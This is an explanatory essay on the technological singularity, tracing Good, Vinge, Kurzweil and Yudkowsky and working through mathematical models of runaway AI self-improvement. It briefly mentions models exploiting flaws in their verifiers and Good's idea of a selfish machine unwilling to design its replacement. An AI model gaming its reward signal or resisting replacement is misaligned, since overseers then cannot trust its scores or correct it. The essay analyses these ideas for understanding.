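# The technological singularity as a runaway point, and whether AI systems could become self-sufficient learners

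## The idea in outline and the terms it needs

The technological singularity, in one sense of the term, is a hypothetical runaway point. AI systems help build better AI systems, and past that point progress keeps speeding up even if the outside supply of people, chips and data stops growing. Most accounts trace the idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that such a machine could design still better ones, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. He thought it more probable than not that the first such machine would be built within the twentieth century.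 He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good had sketched the same idea three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, moving up to that of a human baby at many times the expense, and then to that of the baby Newton for a little more money. People could educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow, which a note at the end defines as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This fairly modest definition compares the speed of progress with the past and doesn't require anything to go to infinity. Good also guessed at a date (1978) and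 admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not.

Suppose a laboratory has an AI system, system 1, that can write and test code. The engineers use it to help build system 2, which takes twelve months. System 2 is better at programming, so they use it to help build system 3, then use system 3 to help build system 4. The time each trip round this loop takes is called the generation time. If system 2 is a big enough improvement, system 3 might take only nine months and system 4 only seven. But engineers tend to make the easy improvements first, so each system may be harder to build than the last. If the better tools only offset the added difficulty, system 3 takes twelve months again, and if they don't fully offset it, system 3 might take fifteen. The loop exists in all these cases, but it resembles Good's explosion only when the generation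 time shortens. His argument that the loop leads to an explosion depends on premises that later writers have attacked one at a time.

### How a learning system learns

Most AI systems of the 2020s learn their behaviour from data, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual design as a network of simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter, and a large model has many billions of them. Training sets these numbers. A program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the correct one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. A language model's examples are stretches of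 text, and its task is to predict what comes next. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular kinds of work.

Using a model after training is called inference, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged. Solving a hard problem therefore doesn't make a model better at similar problems later unless its developers train it further or the software around it saves notes. Recent models can do better on a single problem when given more time, because they write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits much of the progress since January 2025 to this technique and to post-training. An AI agent is a model plus tools, memory and the code that connects them, so a developer (or another AI system) can improve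 an agent without changing its weights.

Much of the recent work on self-improvement uses reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The model tries something and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24. The model writes sixteen attempts, a checking program compares each final answer with 408, and five are right. Training then adjusts the weights to make text like those five more likely and text like the other eleven less likely. Nobody has to write a worked solution. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they use it mostly for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes much of the recent improvement in those two fields to this method, but warns that gains on such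 tasks do not show that models are advancing in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

The verifier is whatever judges the answers. It may be a rule, as with 408, or a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a person, or the model itself. No simple program exists for checking an essay or a research plan, so developers rely on people's preferences or another model's evaluation. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the methods, concludes that every category it covers "lives or dies by the reliability of its improvement signal". The model can learn to exploit a flaw in the verifier, and its rising scores are then weak evidence of improvement.

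All of this uses computation, which people in the field shorten to "compute". Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it for chips. But two laboratories with the same chips can get quite different results if one has better methods. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a laboratory needs to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year.

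Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a study from Google DeepMind, use a slightly higher rate of three times a year and combine it with two other trends. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, and spending on them has grown about 2.5 times a year. Multiplied together, the three give a little over elevenfold growth a year, which the authors round down to ten and call growth in "effective compute". They stress that each factor is uncertain. For the runaway question the three are not on a par. Money and chips come from outside the loop, at least to begin with. Better algorithms come out of research, so an AI system that does research can pass them on to its successor, and the effect is as if the laboratory had bought more hardware. (Trying out new algorithms takes chips as well, which is one reason why the loop might stall.)

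### Measuring capability and growth

Two measures of capability come up often. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many standard tests into a single score. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human.

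*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the second measure. Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do twelve-hour tasks two years later. Cunningham and colleagues say both measures are common and flawed. One flaw has already appeared at the top of METR's scale. METR could rate Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least" 16 hours because it needed new tasks to measure much beyond that.

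Whichever measure we use, the shape of its growth matters more here than its speed. The shape is easiest to see from how long each doubling takes. In the table, all three quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after a year.

| Doubling | Linear growth | Exponential growth | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 to 4 | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
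| 4 to 8 | 48 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 8 to 16 | 96 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Total | 180 months | 48 months | 25 months |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time never changes. It can be very fast without running away. Computation per dollar, for example, has grown by a factor of 1.5 a year for six decades. The last column of the table shows super-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential. If the doubling times shorten quickly enough (more quickly than in the table), infinitely many doublings fit in before a fixed date. The growth is then singular, which means that on paper the quantity passes every finite level by that date. Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite systems, frictions usually reduce the growth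 rate long before then, and the curve bends into an S. They add that nobody yet knows where those frictions set in for the automation of AI research.

### The uses of "recursive self-improvement"

The loop is usually called "recursive self-improvement", but writers use the term for very different things. Cunningham and colleagues observe that some people mean any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost everything since the dawn of humanity. A lathe, for example, can cut the parts for a better lathe. In its essay, Anthropic uses the term much more narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet". A month earlier, in a report on Anthropic's research agenda, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had used the term for something much weaker, signs that AI was helping to speed up AI research.

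Other definitions fall in between. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who made the term popular in the 2000s, meant improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, as distinct from its skill at some task. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits that definition to him, and only the underlying idea of runaway growth to Good. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of self-improving agents, requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes and use the revised version in the next round. The shorter term "self-improvement" is looser still. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, researchers have used it for models that train on text they wrote themselves, agents that edit their own code and systems that carry out AI research. The paper also lists programs that redraft an answer before giving it, although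 redrafting alone does not improve the program itself.

The term is used so loosely that whether something counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, while people still chose the goals. This is clearly recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but not in Anthropic's own sense. Whether it counts in Yudkowsky's sense depends on whether the new Claude models are better at building models. We can't tell from any of these answers whether progress would keep speeding up if Anthropic stopped hiring people and buying chips.

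Salvaggio asks what the word "self" refers to, given that each automated step relies on some signal that stands in for human judgement. This seems a fair complaint about the name but a weaker one about the idea. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risks, notes that the feedback can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, and that no single program has to rewrite itself. On this account, a writer should state how much the people do and where. In 1962, Good had already allowed both for a machine that designs its successor and for one that improves itself. He wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

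This report uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, much as Genewein and colleagues do, to mean any contribution by AI to making better AI, whether a system edits itself or helps build a successor. The term is not very informative unless the degree of automation is also stated. Stronger claims have separate names. "Self-sustaining acceleration", a term from Cunningham and colleagues, means growth whose rate rises as the technology improves, with every outside input held fixed. The runaway point is where this acceleration begins. The report uses "intelligence explosion" in Good's sense, to mean a process in which AI systems design ever better successors and leave human ability far behind. Cunningham and colleagues reserve that phrase for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, a much stronger claim than Good's.

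Holding outside inputs fixed means keeping them constant, so a laboratory with 500 researchers could pass the runaway point and still have all 500, as long as it did not need more to keep accelerating. A system might also need very little from people and still slow down. DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned board games by playing against itself, without studying human games, and Genewein and colleagues cite it as a case where repeated self-improvement levelled off. Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether there is a runaway point, after which AI progress would accelerate on a constant supply of people, chips and data. The second is whether a learning system could do without outside help by supplying for itself the problems, feedback and methods that people now provide.

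## Three meanings of "singularity" and how they differ

When people first applied the word "singularity" to technology, they did not mention AI improving AI, and many people still use it for something other than a runaway point. Some mean only that technology is changing very fast. Others mean that nobody can foresee what will happen once machines are more intelligent than people. These claims need different evidence. Rapid progress, for example, shows that technology is changing fast, but it is weak evidence of a runaway.

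### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the term is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. He wrote only one sentence on the subject, and didn't mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves wildly and takes almost every value, so the phrase may have had as much to do with unpredictability as with speed, though that is a guess.

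Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word to superhuman intelligence in the 1980s and set out his argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, large networks, very close links between people and machines, or biological improvements to the brain. Progress would then become much faster, and he saw no reason why it wouldn't include creating still more intelligent beings "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared the change to the rise of humankind. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be another step of that kind, and at that point "our models must be discarded". He thought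 science-fiction writers had run into the problem first, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they couldn't describe.

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but thought that von Neumann had only normal progress in mind. Vinge himself wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Later in the same paper, however, he says the essence is the "intellectual runaway", without which people would just have some very powerful hardware. Superhuman intelligence and a runaway are different things, but Vinge probably saw no need to choose between them because he expected superhuman minds to start the runaway almost at once.

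The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word its most popular meaning. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, describes the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He derives it from a general law that progress accelerates because each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next. In his account, when one method, such as the vacuum tube, can no longer be improved, another replaces it and overall progress continues. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He also estimated that the pace of technical progress as a whole was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at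 the 2001 rate.

In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil describes a phase of growth so steep that it looks vertical. He says that growth rates would remain finite, and that only people who had not enhanced their minds would see a break in history. But an exponential curve never becomes vertical, and its apparent bend, which Kurzweil calls the "knee of the curve", moves when the scale of the chart changes. We therefore can't date his singularity from the curve alone. He needs some further standard, such as how much change people can keep up with, to arrive at his date of 2045.

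Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the singularity, explains the mathematical sense of the word with the function 1/x, which grows past every finite value as x shrinks towards zero. He thought it unlikely that technology would do the same. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) cites a 2003 publication in which Kurzweil found it hard to see how we could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Kurzweil preferred an equation for doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially but the quantity never becomes infinite.

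### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mixing these ideas together into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
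| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as intelligent can predict what a superhuman mind will do, so the future after that is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds more intelligent than ours can use their intelligence to become more intelligent still | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

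The core claims fit together. Accelerating technology could produce the first superhuman AI, that AI could improve itself, and people might then find the results baffling.

The strong claims conflict with one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, and superhuman AI arrives in 2040. If the forecast is right, something important about the world after 2040 was predictable, which contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. A correct forecast would also contradict the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because superhuman chip designers should have pushed progress far above the old curve. Yudkowsky makes both points. The strong event-horizon and intelligence-explosion claims also conflict with each other, because predicting a steep climb to superintelligence means predicting what superhuman minds will do, which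 is impossible if the strong event-horizon claim is true.

Someone who believes in an event horizon can still make dated forecasts up to that horizon. Based on the steady improvement of computer hardware, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He claimed ignorance mostly about what would happen after it arrived.

I think absolute unpredictability is the hardest of these claims to defend, and few people hold it consistently.

 

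Yudkowsky illustrates this limit on prediction with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it does. But a weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Kurzweil thinks people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity. Even Vinge guesses that superhuman minds would communicate at far higher rates than speech or writing allows. It is more plausible that people would lose the ability to predict the details but could still foresee some of the broad results.

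The disagreement between Kurzweil and Yudkowsky matters more for the question of a runaway. Kurzweil also expects machines to redesign themselves faster and faster, but he writes in *The Six Epochs* that his formula already predicts this. In his account, machine intelligence keeps the trend going once human brains are too slow to sustain it. Yudkowsky thinks the same event breaks the trend. A good argument for his view is that the historical curve comes from a period when human brains of roughly constant speed did all the research, so it can't show what happens when the researchers get faster. Kurzweil could reply that better tools have been making researchers more productive all along, so the curve already includes some of the feedback. How much it includes is an empirical question that a smooth curve doesn't settle.

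### What a runaway adds to fast change

A runaway needs a loop in which a technology directly improves itself. Kurzweil's law covers technology of every kind, from sharp stones to the World Wide Web, but most technologies contribute to their own improvement only indirectly. A faster train gets engineers to work sooner, but it doesn't design trains. An AI system that does AI research contributes directly, because its work produces systems that are better at AI research.

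There also has to be a threshold, which smooth exponential growth lacks. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose engineers make 100 improvements to an AI system, and each improvement lets the system find, on average, 0.9 more of the same size. The 100 lead to 90, then 81, then 73, and the chain dies out after about 1,000 improvements in total. With an average of 1.1, the 100 lead to 110, then 121, then 133, and the chain continues until something else stops it. A small difference in the strength of the feedback therefore makes a very large difference to the outcome.

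Lastly, Kurzweil's accelerating curves depend on growing supplies from outside, which a runaway doesn't need. He explains their extra acceleration partly by investment, because people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in revenue by 2005. His doubly exponential growth is super-exponential, but it might well stop accelerating if the investment stopped growing. To identify a runaway, we therefore need to know what people were adding while the curve rose, as well as the curve's shape.

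### Cases that separate the meanings

Moore's law is the standard example of accelerating change. It also involves a loop, because engineers use computers to design chips. But Ord notes that the industry has needed more and more labour and capital to sustain the doublings, so the law fails the test of independence. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out what might happen if AI systems supplied the labour. If the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the AI researchers would then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, and so on. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord considers this instructive but impractical, since new generations of chips take time to manufacture and physics limits how far they can improve. Still, the example shows that Moore's law becomes a runaway model if the rule for progress stays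 the same but the researchers speed up with the chips.

The Industrial Revolution is harder to classify. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years since industry took off. The latest jump made growth about sixty times faster. Life changed profoundly, and hardly anyone in 1700 could have described the world of 1900, although superhuman minds didn't cause the change. But on Hanson's figures growth moved to a new rate and stayed near it, whereas in a runaway the doubling time would have kept falling. The numbers of people and machines were also growing. Hanson thinks that superhuman intelligence could bring another jump, after which the economy might double every month or even every week. Even then, growth could be exponential,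 with a constant doubling time, rather than a runaway.

The economist Michael Kremer's account of population growth comes closer to a runaway. His 1993 study, which Ord summarises, found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. The usual explanation is that more people have more ideas, and better technology then supports more people. On this pattern, if 10 million people increase by 0.01% a year, 100 million would increase by 0.1% a year, which cuts the doubling time from about 7,000 years to about 700. The pattern didn't last, and world population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

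Kremer's case counts as a runaway if the loop includes all of human society, because the extra people then came from inside it. It doesn't count if people are treated as an outside input, as they are in the question about AI, since the acceleration depended on having more of them. AI could repeat the pattern with chips in place of people. AI products would earn money, the money would buy chips, and the chips would run more AI researchers. Progress could accelerate this way for years without passing the runaway point, which requires progress to keep accelerating even when the supply of chips is constant.

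Hutter distinguishes a "speed explosion", a rapid increase in computing resources, from an "intelligence explosion", in which intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond the human level. For example, a brain emulation (a hypothetical software copy of a human brain) would think faster on a faster computer, but no better. Hutter asks what each explosion would look like to insiders, who live in a simulated society, and to outsiders, who are ordinary people watching it. If everything inside the simulation sped up evenly, the insiders might notice nothing, because their clocks would speed up along with their thoughts. Outsiders could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they could follow only some coarse statistics, and Hutter doubts they would still recognise the process as having anything to do with intelligence.

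So a speed explosion could put the future beyond ordinary people's understanding even if no individual mind had become cleverer. Vinge would probably call this a lesser case. He uses "weak superhumanity" for a human-level mind that merely runs fast, and doubts that a dog's mind would ever reach a human insight, however fast it ran. But speed could be enough for a runaway. Emulations that ran 1,000 times faster than people would do 1,000 years of thinking in a year, though that gain would happen only once. If they used the time to design faster computers for themselves, and the gains outpaced the growing difficulty of the work, each round of design would take less time than the last.

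Hutter also distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, from an outward explosion, which turns more and more matter into computers of the same efficiency. The inward kind is closer to a runaway because it gets more computation out of the same matter. The inward explosion stops when computers are as efficient as physics allows, and the outward one stops when there is no more accessible matter to convert.

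Finally, an AI system might surpass people at medicine, engineering and politics but never improve AI. Its owners might forbid the work, or the remaining improvements might be too hard for it. Hutter agrees with the philosopher David Chalmers that disinclination, a decision not to go on, is the most likely thing to prevent a singularity, although Hutter doesn't think it very likely. The world after such a system could be quite unpredictable, as Vinge expected, but there would be no runaway. Conversely, a system that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else might start a runaway before it surpassed people in most fields.

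### Current usage

AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, reports that writers have used "singularity" inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers no longer use it much. They more often speak of a "takeoff", meaning the transition to superintelligence, which may be sudden ("hard") or gradual ("soft"). A takeoff also differs from a runaway. The researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but expects a slow takeoff. Ordinary improvements by human engineers could also, in principle, cause a hard takeoff.

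Company leaders still like the older word, "singularity." In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that AI had already passed the event horizon and that the takeoff had begun. In July 2026 he said that people were now in the singularity, but he described it as part of "one crazy exponential" with no single decisive tipping point. These remarks combine all three meanings, since the event horizon is Vinge's idea, the takeoff belongs with the intelligence explosion, and the long exponential is Kurzweil's. Taken literally, an exponential with no tipping point has no runaway point either. Altman may well have meant something looser, but then it's hard to say what evidence would prove him wrong.

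Even a carefully worded question can combine these meanings. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed AI researchers about the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The typical answer gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, a figure that has barely changed since 2016. The question describes a feedback loop and sets a demanding standard for speed, but it leaves out whether the acceleration would continue with a fixed supply of chips. A researcher could therefore answer "likely" while expecting much of the speed to come from a huge construction boom.

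The record of AI progress so far has the same problem. Capabilities and spending on chips have both grown quickly, so we would expect a fast rise in capabilities under either accelerating change or the early part of a runaway. The observations in the table would distinguish the three senses more clearly.

| Sense | Observation that would support it | Why it would not support the others |
|---|---|---|
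| Accelerating change | AI overtakes people at research, investment keeps growing, and progress stays on the curve that forecasters drew years earlier | The forecasts still work, and better researchers have not pushed progress above the trend |
| Event horizon | Superhuman systems arrive, and forecasters with good records do no better than chance on what follows, although measured progress is no faster than before | No dated forecast succeeds, and no feedback loop is speeding up |
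| Runaway point | Progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years with the numbers of researchers and chips and the supply of data held constant, roughly as a model of the feedback predicted | Progress has left the old curve, but people can still predict its course |

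## When growth counts as runaway

Someone who says that AI research could run away may mean any of four things: AI systems might be able to do the research, they might actually do all of it, progress might keep accelerating with no further growth in outside help, or capability might in theory reach infinity by a certain date. A laboratory could reach one of these thresholds without reaching the next.

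### Four thresholds

Cunningham and colleagues say AI reaches "R&D automatability" when it can improve technology on its own at least as well as human researchers, at the same cost. A laboratory might still employ people after that, because new methods spread slowly or because the law requires human staff. Even if AI eventually did all the research, the growing difficulty of the work could still slow progress. Good skipped this possibility in his 1965 argument, going straight from a machine that can design better machines to an explosion. Acceleration sustains itself only if better AI researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty.

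Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, and Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use "AI singularity" in much the same way. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones had already made a similar distinction in a chapter on AI and economic growth. In their Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but are finite on every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time. They put Vinge and Solomonoff under Type II and Kurzweil under Type I. Vinge's classification is doubtful because he described his runaway in words and gave no equation that would show which type it is.

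Singular growth doesn't require full automation either. Aghion and colleagues describe an economy in which machines do half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research, and part of the output pays for more machines. In one version, a 1% larger stock of ideas makes new ideas arrive 0.5% faster. Growth is then singular if a 1% improvement in technology raises output by more than 0.5%. This result requires machines to substitute for people fairly easily. Otherwise, the tasks that people still do slow growth enough to prevent a singularity. The stock of machines also keeps growing in this economy, so the result doesn't show that a runaway could happen with a fixed supply of chips.

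### How strong the feedback has to be

Many mathematical models of the loop start from one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is the capability of the AI systems, dA/dt is the speed at which it is rising, and k is a constant. The exponent r describes how strongly current capability affects that speed. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed. If r is 0.5, doubling A multiplies the speed by about 1.4, and if r is 1.5, by about 2.8. The table shows what happens when A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year.

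| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

With r at 1.5, A quadruples in a year, then in six months, then in three months, so infinitely many quadruplings fit into two years. With r at 0.5, A also gains more each year than the year before, which people might loosely call acceleration. But its percentage growth rate falls from 100% a year at the start to about 51% after 1.9 years. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the percentage rate to rise, which in this equation happens only when r is above 1.

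In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) solved the equation for exponents (r) just above 1 and was surprised that they still produce an infinity. With the starting values in the table, A becomes infinite after 1/(r − 1) years, which is 10 years for an exponent of 1.1 and 100 years for 1.01. The date moves further away as r approaches 1, but disappears only when r is exactly 1.

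Ord, who works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains where r might come from. He starts with a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones in which the speed of research is proportional to L^λ × A^(1 − β). L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, since doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Suppose that AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research, and that A measures how efficiently they use those chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A gives A^λ × A^(1 − β), so r is 1 + λ − β.

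Growth accelerates in this model only if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and progress runs away. If β is instead 0.9, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls, even though AI does all the research in both cases. The model strictly describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, because real AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. He adds that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing.

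Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities, which lets them include more than one route through the loop. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement in algorithms directly makes further improvements come 0.5% faster and also raises the capability of the AI systems by 0.8%. If each 1% of capability speeds up research by 0.5%, the route through capability adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4%. The total is 0.9%, which is below 1%, so the growth rate falls. This total plays the same role as r, but it can change over time. It could rise above 1% for a while and then fall back when something else runs short, such as chips for experiments.

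### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with A^r, any growth that is faster than exponential also reaches infinity by some date. Ord shows that this is a consequence of using a power of A, and not a general rule. He lets the speed of improvement be any function f(A) and works out how long the whole climb takes. If A is rising by 10 units a year, the next unit takes about a tenth of a year. In general, each small gain takes a time equal to its size divided by f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives:

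t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, A becomes infinite after that much time. The function must also stay above zero, or A would stop rising. For A^1.5, starting from 1, the total is two years, as in the table. For plain exponential growth, the total is infinite.

If f(A) = A log A, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, so it keeps rising, but slowly. If A starts at 2 and we measure time in years, A is 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 27 quadrillion after four. This overtakes every exponential, but the integral has no finite total, so A is finite on every date. This is the doubly exponential growth that Kurzweil preferred.

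The difference is easier to see in the doubling times. The earlier example of super-exponential growth had doublings of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, which is 12 months divided by 1, 2, 3 and 4. If that pattern continues, the first ten doublings take about 35 months and the first thousand about 90. The total time grows slowly but without limit, so infinitely many doublings never finish by any date. But if the doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, each half as long as the one before, infinitely many of them take only 24 months in total. The two series have the same first two terms and differ by only one month in the third.

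Something like A log A could arise in practice. In Ord's example, a population of AI researchers grows, and each researcher's productivity also rises slightly, in proportion to the logarithm of the population, because it benefits from the others' work. Moravec had already found that multiplying A by its logarithm produces no infinity, while multiplying it by the square of the logarithm does. Ord concedes that growth would behave this way only within a narrow zone, and that duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily move it outside that zone. The zone is much wider when the model includes the time each loop takes.

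### Why generation time matters

These equations assume that every gain helps immediately. In practice, engineers have to finish a better AI system before it can help them build the next one. Ord compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. We can ignore steps that short, but a generation of AI systems may take months or years.

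Suppose the loop takes a year and each pass adds A² to A. With instant feedback and a starting value of 1, A would become infinite after one year. With yearly steps, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. It can't reach infinity, because any period contains a finite number of steps and each adds a finite amount.

The doubling time in this example falls to about 34 days in the fifth year and 17 days in the sixth. It approaches zero, even though each generation still takes one year. Ord therefore thinks doubling times are a good test for super-exponential growth but a poor one for singular growth.

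For A to become infinite by a certain date, there must be infinitely many trips round the loop before then. Ord's theorem gives two conditions:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time.
- The gains must add up to more than any finite amount. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

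Growth in steps is singular if and only if both conditions hold. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many trips fit in before any date, so A is still finite at that date, however large the gains are. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed it, even after infinitely many trips. If both conditions hold, infinitely many trips finish by a fixed date and carry A past every level.

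A can become infinite even if the gains stay the same size. If the loop takes 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on, and each pass adds one unit to A, A becomes infinite after 24 months. The steps on the graph stay the same height but get narrower until the line turns vertical. Singular growth therefore comes from the loop getting shorter, and bigger improvements each time are not enough to produce it.

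This also means that singular growth can be very slow. In one of Ord's examples, the generation time shrinks as 1/n^1.01, and trip n adds only 1/n to A. Both conditions hold. If the first trip takes a year, A becomes infinite after about 101 years, but after 100 years it has gained only about 500 units. The loop with a fixed time of one year never becomes infinite, but it passes 3 million by its fifth year. Someone worried about how quickly AI might change would have much more reason to fear the fixed-time loop.

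### Solomonoff's doublings with a one-month floor

The series of doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on reaches infinity at the end of year four and meets both of Ord's conditions. It simplifies a calculation in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), where the cost of computing halves every four years at first, then every two years once AI systems can do as much as the whole community of human computer scientists. A fixed annual budget buys more and more AI, which makes the cost of computing fall faster.

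Solomonoff calculated how long his equations would take to reach infinity under three annual budgets. With a budget that could buy AI equal to the whole human community at the starting price, they took 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget they took 11 years, and with a hundredth they took 21.5 years, so cutting spending a hundredfold made the time less than five times as long. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, but he still expected the AI community to grow by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years.

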